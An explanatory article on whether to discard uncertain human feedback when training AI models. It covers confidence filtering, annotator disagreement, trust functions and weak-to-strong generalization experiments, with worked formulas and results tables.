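# Discarding Uncertain Human Feedback or Learning Beyond Human Judgment

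## Why uncertain human labels create a dilemma

Developers train AI models on human judgments. A person marks a model's answer correct or incorrect, or picks the better of two answers, and training then pushes the model towards output that would be judged well. A judgment used for training is called a label. The judge is whoever supplies the label, such as a crowd worker, a doctor or, in many experiments, a second AI model. The ground truth is the correct label, which may differ from the one the judge gave.

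Some human labels are uncertain because the judge hesitated, two judges disagreed, or the question was too hard. One response is confidence filtering, which means training only on labels whose confidence score passes some threshold. This makes the data cleaner, but it tends to remove the hard cases, where future models will most need supervision. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, so a filter that keeps only confident human labels would keep almost no labels for such code.

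### From a judgment to a trained model

In the simplest arrangement, a model learns to output the same labels that people assign. For example, a developer might train a classifier on comments that people have marked "toxic" or "not toxic".

Chat assistants need a less direct training method, because nobody can write down the one right reply to a request. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) developed such a method on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the one they preferred. Scoring everything the system did by hand would have taken far too many hours, so the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the contractors' choices. The reward model then scored the system's behaviour during training, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of it.

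A reward model for text assigns each answer a score r. The usual formula for turning two scores into a predicted preference, the Bradley-Terry model, is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73% and a gap of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices, and a further stage trains the language model to favour high-scoring answers. Developers can also skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preference pairs, using the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Either way, the language model learns from whatever the labels contain, including mistakes.

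### How doubt gets recorded, and then lost

Christiano and colleagues let their contractors say that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. They stored a tie as a 50/50 preference, which pulls the two clips' scores together, but left the "cannot compare" pairs out of the database. Abstentions, where a judge declined to label a case, therefore had no effect on training, so this line of work used a mild form of filtering from early on.

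Other projects have annotators rate how strongly they prefer an answer. For the models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's annotators rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. Meta trained on pairs in the top two grades and discarded pairs with similar responses. More commonly, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers reduce the ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" and discard the strength. Under the formula above, a barely preferred answer then counts exactly as much in training the reward model as an obviously better one. Meta had used the strength as a margin for Llama 2, so if one answer scored 5 and the other 2, training required an extra gap of 3 between their rewards. It dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

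Doubt also appears as disagreement between annotators. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes behind two preference datasets. Setting aside ties and slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed about the better answer in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Most users of such data never see this disagreement because the votes are typically reduced to the majority choice. The public release of HelpSteer2 also left out the samples with high disagreement.

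When the judge is a model, it outputs its uncertainty as probabilities, such as 70% "correct" and 30% "incorrect". A developer can round these to a single answer (a hard label) or train on them directly (a soft label). Burns and colleagues used soft labels for their language tasks.

### Where the doubt comes from

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a kind of measurement. They attribute variation in labels to the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable habits, passing lapses, and real differences in what annotators take the right answer to be. For deciding what to discard, it is more useful to group labels slightly differently, by whether a good label would have required more care, an agreed standard, more information or more skill.

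Carelessness is the cheap case. People get tired and click the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, which means that even the most lopsided comparison comes out wrong about one time in twenty. If such slips fall on easy and hard cases roughly alike, dropping them costs little beyond the price of the labels, since plenty of similar cases remain. (Finding them is another matter. A person who has slipped often doesn't know it, so disagreement with other judges is a better clue than the person's own confidence.)

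Ambiguity and conflicting values are different, because there may be no single ground truth to recover. Zhang and colleagues sorted the disagreements in their two datasets by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Different preferences about length contributed to 38% and 44% of the disagreements, ambiguous prompts to 20% and 22%, and outright errors in the answers to 14% and 24%. In a study of 500 items on whether one sentence follows from another, Chew and colleagues found that ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a label that differed from the consensus. That figure is partly circular, because they identified ambiguity from the annotation patterns themselves, but surface features such as sentence length explained almost nothing.

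Experts also disagree, including when the stakes are high. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented mental-health prompts. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 0.40 is usually considered the bare minimum, and it was lowest on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their ratings. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third judged in light of culture. Three raters are too few to show how psychiatrists in general divide, but they are enough to show that trained people can disagree on principle rather than through carelessness. Discarding such cases removes evidence of disagreement rather than errors, and it affects the suicide prompts before those about attention deficits,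 where the three agreed most.

Keeping the contested cases does not by itself solve this. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on averaged ratings from 1 to 5 and measured the gap between its scores for two answers. The gap was nearly as large when annotators strongly preferred different answers (1.34) as when they agreed (1.57).

People are sometimes uncertain because they lack information that someone could often have provided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people five minutes to answer multiple-choice questions about short stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Four participants working alone averaged 49%. A filter would discard many of those answers, though another twenty minutes of reading would have turned them into good labels. In other cases, the missing information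 doesn't exist. Jafari's psychiatrists would normally draw on a patient's history and body language, and the same reply may help one person and harm another, but the prompts were invented, so there was no patient to ask about.

Annotators may also lack the skill to label correctly. Bowman and colleagues set questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that runs up to professional level. The four participants scored 57% without help, and more care would not have fixed this. Chew and colleagues give the example of an annotator with no medical knowledge who marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false on two separate occasions. This is a systematic error, a mistake in a regular pattern, so a model can learn to copy it, and asking the same person again will not expose it. Discarding uncertain labels does the most harm here because it removes everything above a certain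 level of difficulty, rather than scattered examples.

In real data, the four causes occur together. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) notes that error and legitimate difference can occur in the same set of annotations, and a two-against-two vote looks the same whichever produced it. A single confidence threshold therefore treats four different problems the same way.

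### What filtering controls

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, supply the cleanest way to state the dilemma. They divide all cases into a covered set, where the judge gives a label, and an uncovered set, where the judge abstains or is not confident enough. Training sees only the covered set. The finished model has to deal with both. So

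total error = (retained share × error on retained cases) + (discarded share × error on discarded cases)

Filtering acts on the first product. It raises purity, the share of retained labels that are right, by lowering coverage, the share of cases, or of kinds of case, that still have a label. The filtered data does not determine the error on the cases left out. Developers often correct for under-represented cases by giving them extra weight, but they can't do that here because the retained and discarded sets do not overlap, so the training data contains no examples of the discarded cases to weight.

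Suppose a judge labels 1,000 cases yes or no. The judge is right on 95% of the 600 easy cases and 60% of the 400 hard ones. Suppose also, generously, that the judge's confidence perfectly separates the easy cases from the hard ones.

| Training set | Right labels | Wrong labels | Purity | Hard cases covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 labels | 810 | 190 | 81% | 400 of 400 |
| Easy cases only | 570 | 30 | 95% | 0 of 400 |

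The filter raises the share of correct labels from 81% to 95%, but it deletes 240 correct labels along with 160 wrong ones.

Suppose a model trained on the easy cases matches ground truth on 95% of them, making 30 mistakes. On the hard cases it might make none, for a total error rate of 3%, or it might get every one wrong, for a total of 43%. If it does no better than a coin toss on them, the total is 23%. The labels in the training set are compatible with all of these outcomes. The judge's error rate is 19%, so the filtered model beats the judge only if it gets more than 60% of the hard cases right without training on labels for any of them.

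A model that faithfully copies all 1,000 labels also copies the judge's 19% error, and it does better only if it somehow fails to learn the mistakes. A developer who discards the uncertain labels is hoping the model will generalize from easy cases to hard ones, while a developer who keeps them is hoping it will generalize from flawed labels to sound behaviour.

How well a model handles examples without labels depends on the model as much as on the labels it learns from. Lang and colleagues give a toy example in which a crude rule labels a review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise abstains. A classifier that only weighs words can fit those labels perfectly by learning the two words, but it is then useless on every other review. A classifier built on a pretrained language model's representation of sentences does reasonably well on the reviews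 the rule left unlabeled. Both classifiers learn from identical labels, with the same purity and coverage, so the difference in their results comes almost entirely from the models.

### A weak model in place of the human

Nobody can measure that second half directly for the cases that matter most, because if people cannot judge a task, there is no ground truth with which to score the model. Researchers instead simulate the problem on tasks where they know the right answers, using a weak model in place of the human judge and a stronger model in place of the future system. These experiments need no human participants and run quickly.

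Burns and colleagues set the pattern, which later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has kept. They train a small model on ground truth, and its accuracy is the weak performance. They have it label fresh examples and train a large model, the student, on those labels. Finally they train a copy of the large model on ground truth, to see how well it can do with perfect supervision, and call the result the strong ceiling. Weak-to-strong generalization has occurred if the student outperforms the weak model that taught it. The standard measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

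PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak judge scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75, so the student has closed three quarters of the gap between the judge's score and the ceiling. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than the judge, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well with weak labels as it would have with perfect ones.

Even a student with a PGR of 0.75 gets a quarter of the cases wrong in this example, and when teacher and ceiling are close together, a difference of one percentage point can change the PGR a lot. Burns and colleagues also point out gaps in the analogy. Future models will probably have a detailed picture of how humans think, so they may copy human errors more easily than today's students copy a small model's errors. The large models in these experiments had also been trained on a lot of text by people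 who could do the tasks, which may have made good performance artificially easy to draw out. The design has another limit, since a weak model is a fair stand-in for a judge who lacks skill but a poor one for three psychiatrists with different ideas of good care.

### Four answers

The first approach is to train only on confident labels and rely on the model to extend what it learns. In *Trust Functions* (2026), a small network predicts whether each of a weak model's labels is right, and the student trains only on the labels with high trust scores, partly because ordinary confidence scores often give high trust to confident errors. A second approach is to train on the weak labels as they are, because students in the OpenAI experiments mostly outperformed their teachers. A third is to keep the doubtful cases but correct or replace their labels before training. The fourth, called scalable oversight,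 is to help people judge better first. Researchers test it by "sandwiching", in which non-experts supervise a model and experts check the result afterwards.

Some proposals combine scalable oversight with weak-to-strong generalization. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post from the OpenAI side of this work, proposes using better oversight where people can provide it and relying on generalization for the rest, which it acknowledges involves a "leap of faith on generalization". In *scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, Ansh sketches a procedure in which a rater reads a model's critiques of two answers, picks one and states a confidence. Ansh leaves open whether the developer then trains on the confident choices alone or on all of them with an added term that rewards the model for making confident predictions.

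## The case for training only on confident labels

In the worked example above, a filter that kept only the easy cases deleted 240 correct labels along with 160 wrong ones. The case for filtering is that losing correct labels can be worthwhile if it also removes wrong ones, because a wrong label pushes a model towards a mistake and a missing label doesn't. If the judge's mistakes follow a pattern, a strong model can readily learn it. A pretrained model also already has much of the relevant knowledge, so a modest number of clean examples may be enough to show it which task people want done. A larger set full of errors would teach it the slightly different task of predicting what the judge will say.

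### How much harm wrong labels do

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured how much wrong answers in the training data harm a model's performance in mathematics. In the training they studied, a model attempts a problem and a program rewards it if its answer matches a stored one. Earlier studies had reported that models improved almost as much when the stored answers were wrong. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers in one such dataset and found that 8 were right. Some problems had more than one valid answer, and the checking program had sometimes missed a correct answer in an unfamiliar format. Zhu and Kang removed the correct answers they could find, 16.4% of the data, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the remaining 12,769 problems. Its accuracy was 8.5% to 10% lower than that of the same model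 trained on clean data.

The loss grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5% when one answer in ten was wrong to 9.8% when all of them were. Zhu and Kang also tried five improved training algorithms, including one designed to correct for noisy rewards, on data in which half the answers were wrong. All five stayed 3.1% to 7.3% behind ordinary training on clean data.

These wrong answers came from the model's own failed attempts, so the model already tended to produce them and collected 149% more reward during training than it did on clean data. When it had several tries at each test problem, it then solved fewer problems than it had before training. This illustrates, on a small scale, the worry that systematic errors are harmful because a model learns a mistake most easily when the mistake fits what it already tends to do.

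Human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from a dataset that pairs ordinary questions with database queries, found faults in 372, and corrected those by hand. Five models scored 5.7% to 12.1% higher after training on the corrected set than after training on the original. That is strong evidence that wrong labels harm training, but the experiment compared wrong labels with corrected ones. Discarding the faulty examples instead would have left only 228, and the experiment did not test how well a model would do if trained on those alone.

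### Filtering on the judge's own confidence

When the judge is a model, the filter that takes the least compute uses the probability the model assigned to its own answer. Developers usually average this probability over the words of the answer, so that long answers don't look doubtful just because of their length. They can also ask the judge to state its confidence in words or numbers, or ask it the same question several times and check whether the answer changes.

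Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, built an early filter on repeated questions. They shuffled the options of multiple-choice questions, had GPT-4o reword mathematics problems, and collected the weak model's answer to each version. They then computed the entropy of the answers, a measure of how widely they scatter:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

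Here pₖ is the share of versions that received answer k. If every version gets the same answer, the entropy H is 0. In Guo and Yang's example, a weak model answers 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5% to five versions of one question. The shares are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which gives an entropy of 1.05. Five different answers would give 1.61. Guo and Yang kept the half of the questions with the lowest entropy and trained the stronger model only on those.

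On all four of Guo and Yang's datasets, the weak model's accuracy fell steadily as entropy rose, so the score did track correctness. They ran four pairs of models on each dataset, and the student trained on the filtered set beat the one trained on the unfiltered set in 14 of the 16 comparisons. The filtered set was larger because it included several rewordings of each retained question, but filtering also helped in 14 comparisons when they cut the filtered set to the size of the unfiltered one.

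The biggest gains came on a test of everyday ethical judgment. A Llama 2 model with 79.0% accuracy supervised a Llama 3 model, which fell to 60.5% when it trained on all the labels and reached 80.9% when it trained on the filtered ones. The filter mostly prevented damage there, since the student ended up only slightly better than its teacher. In one pairing on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, filtering lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 45.8%. On grade-school mathematics, the Llama 2 teacher was right only 5.8% of the time, so even the most consistent half of its labels contained few good ones, and no student scored above 7.4%.

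Guo and Yang also tried keeping every question and giving the more frequent answers more weight in training. Filtering scored higher in ten of their sixteen comparisons, re-weighting scored higher in five, and one was a tie. Filtering should have won by a wider margin if doubtful labels were mostly harmful.

### Agreement between judges, and near-ties

With human judges, developers more often rely on agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's procedure for a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. Three to five people rated each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, but annotators could reject both answers, and one such vote removed the pair. NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed most closely, dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart, and rounded their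 average to a whole number. It would therefore drop a pair rated −1, +1 and +2. Ratings of −1, +1 and +1 average 0.33, which rounds to zero, a tie. NVIDIA published the ties but left them out when training its reward models.

The finished data shows very high agreement, 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but Wang and colleagues credit this partly to the filtering. Leaving out ties also removes a larger share of the multilingual data, where ratings cluster around a tie, than of the general, science and coding data, where they cluster around one response being "better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, or that the annotators, who came from a different contractor, may have been more inclined to hedge. If the annotators were hedging, a pair can be dropped from training because of their rating habits. NVIDIA later used HelpSteer3 data to train the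 reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), so choices made while cleaning a dataset can affect later models.

For Llama 3, Meta filtered pairs by strength of preference, discarding those whose preferred answer was only slightly or marginally better. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta did this both when training the reward model and when training the language model directly on preferences. A good argument for this rule is that a near-tie left in the data would count as much as a clear win.

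With a fixed threshold, such a rule discards a larger share of comparisons as models improve. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that, over 14 batches of comparisons collected while Meta was improving its chat models, the share of pairs that annotators rated "negligibly better or unsure" rose dramatically, because they were increasingly choosing between two good answers. The amount discarded also depends heavily on the threshold. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the required gap between two answers' scores from one point to five cut the number of usable pairs from 148,764 to 1,815.

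Agreement filters can also run almost without people. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept 26 million of 40 million preference pairs. People and language models first reviewed about a million pairs together. A reward model trained on the results then screened the rest, and pairs whose existing label matched its confident prediction went directly into the final set. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified labels, helped with the selection.

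In the first stage, though, before applying their filter, Liu and colleagues deliberately collected more labels on the hard cases. For every pair that the reward model got wrong, they fetched up to eight similar pairs for labelling, but for a pair it got right with 90% confidence, they fetched only one.

It is hard to tell how common this is at the largest developers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of their published documents, found only a vague mention of model-based quality selection for Llama 4.

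### Learning which labels to trust

The strongest results for filtering come from *Trust Functions*, which trains a small network to predict whether a weak model's label is right. The network takes as input the weak model's hidden state at the last word of its answer, rather than its stated confidence. The hidden state is the long list of numbers inside the model from which it computes its output, and it may contain signs of an error that the final answer does not show.

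The researchers had the weak model, or teacher, answer a set of questions with known answers, called the source set. They marked each answer right or wrong and trained the network to predict the mark from the hidden state. The teacher then answered a target set without true labels. The network gave each of these answers a trust score between 0 and 1, and the student trained on the highest-scoring ones.

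For world knowledge, the source was MMLU and the targets were five other multiple-choice collections. For mathematics, the researchers mostly trained the network on MATH, a standard set of problems, used it to filter teachers' answers to Olympiad-style problems, and tested the students on AIME, an American competition. For chess, the source and target were separate batches of puzzles from the website Lichess. In the table, "random" means weak labels chosen without a filter, and "confident" means those the teacher gave the highest probability. All figures are percentages of test questions answered correctly.

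| Task | Teacher and student | Teacher | Student before | Random | Confident | Trusted | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | Qwen3 0.6B, 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| World knowledge | OLMo2 1B, 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Mathematics (AIME) | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 45.8 | 43.0 | 41.3 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
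| Chess | Qwen3 0.6B, 14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess | OLMo2 1B, 13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

The trusted labels beat both the random and the confident ones in every row, and in five of the six rows they came within a point of ground truth or passed it. Across all eight pairings in world knowledge, the difference from ground truth was too small to be statistically reliable in five, while the trusted labels were better in one and worse in two. In chess they were better in four of eight and worse in three. (The zeros are there because the students could not produce moves in the required form before training.)

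The fourth row best supports the argument that opened this section. Training on random weak labels made the Llama model worse than no training, and training on the confident ones made it worse still. Training on the trusted ones added more than five points. In the AIME row, however, the filter beat random selection by only 0.6 points.

Keeping only the answers on which two weak teachers agreed gave mixed results. The OLMo2 13B student reached 76.7%, above random selection but well below the trusted labels, while the Qwen3 14B student reached 85.1%, slightly less than with random labels. Large ready-made reward models were stronger alternatives. One with 72 billion parameters, specialised in mathematics, scored 23.3% against the trust function's 22.0% on the one small student where the researchers compared them with the weakest teacher. Someone who already has a reward model that judges answers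 better than a weak teacher may not need to study the teacher's hidden states.

Two design choices limit what these comparisons show. First, every method in the table received the same number of training examples, so the "random" students trained on a sample of the weak labels rather than the whole pool. This isolates the quality of the selection, but it does not show whether a developer with a large pool would do better to use all of it. Second, the researchers used true labels to set the number of examples for world knowledge and AIME. For world knowledge, they used the number of correct answers the teacher gave on the target set, up to 2,000. A developer without ground truth would have to choose the number some other way.

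### Cleaner labels or easier cases?

The trust function picked chess puzzles with lower difficulty ratings than random selection did, so the students might have gained from easier puzzles rather than cleaner labels. The researchers tested this by building a second random set with the same mix of difficulty ratings as the trusted set, but with labels about as unreliable as those in the ordinary random set.

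| Chess student | Random | Random, same difficulty as trusted | Trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 22.1 | 24.8 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 29.7 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.7 | 32.7 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 38.1 | 35.9 | 44.1 |

Easier puzzles account for 2.7 of the 3.3 points gained by the smallest student and about a third of the 4B student's gain. The two largest students did slightly worse when trained on easier puzzles with unreliable labels, so their improvement must come from something else, probably cleaner labels. About 95% of the trusted labels were right, whereas the teacher solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles. Clean labels helped the strong students most, which is encouraging for filtering because those are the students that matter for supervising future models. However, the case for filtering is weaker if a student can reach 38.1% after training on labels that were mostly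 wrong.

The researchers also replaced the teacher's moves in the trusted set with the official solutions. The 14B student then scored 43.6%, almost the same as before and well above the 39.9% it scored when trained on an equal number of other puzzles with official solutions. The trusted set's advantage over ground truth for this student therefore came mainly from the choice of puzzles. A chess engine judged some of the "wrong" moves that the filter kept to be stronger than the official ones, which may explain why replacing them did not help. The choice of puzzles did not help the 4B and 8B students, which scored about a point lower when trained on the trusted puzzles with official solutions than when trained on the other puzzles.

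### A chain of teachers

If a filtered student outperforms its teacher, it can become the next teacher. The researchers tried this in chess, where they had enough puzzles for several rounds, starting with the 0.6B Qwen3 model and working up through the family to the 14B model. The final 14B student solved 48.2% of the test puzzles, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the 0.6B model and 46.1% when it learned directly from the 8B model. A chain without filtering reached 39.1%.

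With filtering, results improved at each step of the chain of models, though errors could easily have built up. This matters for the larger hope behind weak-to-strong generalization, because people may have to supervise models much more capable than themselves through intermediate models. But the task was the same throughout, and the researchers used official solutions to train their filters. A real chain would need to reach tasks for which people have no solutions.

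### Choosing a threshold

In practice a developer has to decide how high a trust score is high enough. The study offers a rule for this. The developer takes a small sample of the target cases, obtains true labels for it, and looks at the cases that score above a proposed threshold. If n cases pass and a fraction r̂ of their weak labels are wrong, the upper bound on the true error rate among retained labels is

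U = r̂ + √(log(1/δ) / (2n))

where log is the natural logarithm and δ is the risk of being wrong that the developer will accept. The second term allows for luck in the sample. The developer chooses the lowest threshold for which U stays below a target, because that keeps the most data.

Suppose 500 cases pass and 20 of their labels are wrong, so r̂ is 4%, and the developer accepts a 5% risk. Then log(1/0.05) is about 3.0, dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0030, and the square root is 0.055. The bound is 4% + 5.5%, or about 9.5%, so this threshold meets a 10% target but not a 5% one. More than half of the bound is allowance for luck. Halving that allowance takes four times as many labelled cases, and reducing it to one percentage point takes about 15,000.

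The guarantee holds only for a single threshold fixed in advance. Someone who tries many thresholds and picks the best is more likely to pick one that did well by chance. The standard correction divides δ by the number of thresholds tried, and with 3,000 candidates the bound in this example rises from 9.5% to about 14.5%. The researchers had this problem in chess. With 3,000 labelled puzzles and a target of 10%, the uncorrected rule gave a threshold of 0.895, which kept 16.1% of the pool. After the correction, the lowest bound was 15.1%, so no threshold qualified. They used the uncorrected rule, and the error rate on fresh puzzles stayed below 10%, although nothing guaranteed that it would. They suggest trying only about 100 thresholds, or choosing the threshold on one part of the sample and checking it on another.

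### What the filter needs and what it leaves out

A trust function needs true labels from a related task, and the threshold rule needs them from the target task itself. Labels from a related task are often easy to get, because old and well-studied tasks have plenty of them. In chess, a thousand examples were enough to train a usable network, though 50,000 gave a much better one. But the related task has to resemble the target quite closely. A network trained on one multiple-choice collection and applied to others ranked a correct label above a wrong one about 92% of the time. One trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions did so 56% of the time, barely better than chance. For the million lines of code in the earlier example, people might have neither a similar enough task with labels nor a labelled sample of the target.

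The filter favored easy cases even more strongly in mathematics than in chess. With the 1.7B teacher, it kept 239 of the 335 easiest Olympiad-style problems but only 14 of the 890 hardest. An automatic checker confirmed 76% of the retained answers at the easiest level and 21% at the hardest. An overall purity figure doesn't show this drop because easy problems dominate the average. The students still improved on AIME, so training on mostly easy problems did carry over to some extent, but these results provide little evidence about problems far beyond the teacher's ability.

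Meta found that losing hard examples can outweigh the gain in quality from filtering. For Llama 3's coding data, it had earlier versions of the model grade each answer pass or fail on correctness and on style, and kept only answers that passed both. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that benchmark scores fell at first, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate share of the challenging prompts. Meta kept the strict standard but had some of the answers to the hardest prompts revised until they passed, and it reports that this balance of quality and difficulty gave the best performance.

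## The case for training on weak labels as they are

Meta's benchmark scores fell when its filter removed too many hard prompts, so hard examples can be worth keeping even when few of their answers pass inspection. Like the case for filtering, the case for training on every label, including the doubtful ones, assumes that a pretrained model already has much of the relevant knowledge. If the model can already tell working code from broken code, the labels only have to indicate that this is the task, and they can do so even when many of them are wrong.

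Labels on hard cases can help show a model which rule it should learn. On easy programs, "this code works" and "this code is short and tidy" may give the same answers, so a model trained only on those programs could learn either rule. The two rules give different answers on long, messy programs, and labels from a judge who is right about them only 60% of the time can still favour the first rule. But if the judge passes anything that looks correct, the labels on these programs fit "this looks correct to a reviewer" better than "this code works", and the model may learn to predict the reviewer's judgment.

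Much therefore depends on the pattern of the mistakes. In the earlier worked example, the judge got 160 of 400 hard cases wrong, or 40%. If those mistakes were random, nothing about a case would predict whether its label was wrong, so a student with enough examples would fit the labels best by giving the right answer a probability of 60% every time. Its preferred answer would then be right on every hard case. But if the judge always failed on programs with several interacting parts, a student that could recognise such programs would fit the labels best by failing on them too.

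### The OpenAI experiments

Burns and colleagues tested the idea on models from the GPT-4 family that had only been pretrained. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. For the language tests, they turned 22 public datasets, on topics such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, into yes/no questions. The judge trained on half of each dataset and labelled the other half for the students. In chess, the models had to find the best first move in a puzzle, with 50,000 puzzles for the judge and another 50,000 for the students. The third test used the human comparisons that had been used to train ChatGPT's reward model.

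Students outperformed their judges in nearly every pairing, but the percentage of the performance gap they recovered (PGR) varied widely.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of a larger student | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 20% even with very weak judges, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises | A confidence loss, explained below |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest judges, sometimes above 40% when judge and student are close in size | PGR falls | A chain of intermediate models |
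| ChatGPT reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | PGR stays low | Extra training on the text of the answers |

The reward-modelling result deserves the most weight because, of the three, it is the closest to how developers train assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. In chess, some large student models that learned from much weaker judges did worse than the same models with no puzzle training.

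The remedies in the last column were also specific to their tasks. The chain of models gave only small gains on the language tasks in early tests and none in reward modelling. In the extra training for reward modelling, the student learned to predict the text of all the candidate answers, good and bad, without seeing which ones people preferred. This raised the PGR by 10 to 20 points, perhaps because it made the relevant distinctions more prominent inside the model before it saw any labels.

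### What the student copies

In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the judge, its accuracy against ground truth rose at first and then began to fall well before it had seen all the data once. Because it had not yet repeated any examples, it was learning the judge's general pattern of mistakes, which carried over to new cases, rather than memorising individual labels. Stopping at the best point would have added about 5 points to the PGR in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but a developer can find that point only with true labels. On the language tasks, choosing when to stop by agreement with weak labels held back from training gave a PGR about 10 points lower than stopping at the best point.

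How often a student agrees with its judge also shows whether it has copied the judge's mistakes. If a judge is right 70% of the time, a perfect student agrees with it on 70% of cases. The students in these experiments often agreed with their judges more often than the judges were right, so they had copied some of the mistakes. Larger students copied less, however, and on the language tasks their agreement fell most steeply on the cases the judge got wrong. This is surprising, since a larger model has more capacity to fit any pattern, including errors, and it is the most encouraging result here for anyone who hopes to supervise much stronger models.

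The main objection is that future models may find human errors much easier to copy. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the judge's verdict to every question, so that the student could simply copy it. The average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%, or from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. The test exaggerates the problem, because a future model would have to work out the human verdict for itself, but it shows how much the good results depend on imitation being hard.

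A second set of experiments varied the kind of mistake in the labels. Using a dataset of science questions, Burns and colleagues built judges from a subset of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the judge's answers exactly. These students were only slightly more accurate than their judges. When the researchers instead flipped true labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the judges' labels, the students were far more accurate than the labels they learned from. The researchers then added random flips to one of the easily copied judges' labels. The student's accuracy was close to the judge's accuracy before the flips, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

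For human labels, this suggests that training on everything copes well with careless slips, which average out over a large dataset, but not with systematic errors from lack of skill, which cluster on the hard cases this approach is meant to preserve. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* likewise reports that some weak labels harm the student, and its method avoids weak labels on questions the student can already answer.

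### Letting the student overrule the judge

Burns and colleagues' auxiliary confidence loss keeps every case in training but lets the student's own answer count against the judge's. For a yes/no question, the judge's label is a probability w that the answer is yes, and the student produces its own probability. The method turns the student's probability into a firm answer h, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. It sets the cutoff so that exactly half the cases in each batch count as yes, to match the even split in the data. The student then trains towards a mixture of the two:

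target = (1 − α) × w + α × h

Suppose the judge leans towards no with a label of 0.3, the student's firm answer is yes, and α is 0.75. The target is then 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Ordinary training would push the student towards 0.3, but the mixture pushes it towards a fairly confident yes.

The weight α starts at 0 and rises steadily over the first fifth of training, so the judge's labels dominate while the student is still learning which task to do. In the example, the target passes 0.5 once α exceeds about 0.29. The final value of α is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. If the judge is certain the answer is no (a label of 0) and the student answers yes, a weight of 0.5 gives a target of 0.5, which favours neither answer, while a weight of 0.75 gives a target of 0.75, which favours the student's answer.

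On the language tasks, the loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest judge and the largest student. Students copied fewer of the judge's mistakes, and in a few settings their answers matched the ground truth more often than the labels they had trained on. The loss also reduced overfitting. When the gap between judge and student was large, stopping training at the ideal moment added only about 5 points to the PGR, compared with 15 under ordinary training.

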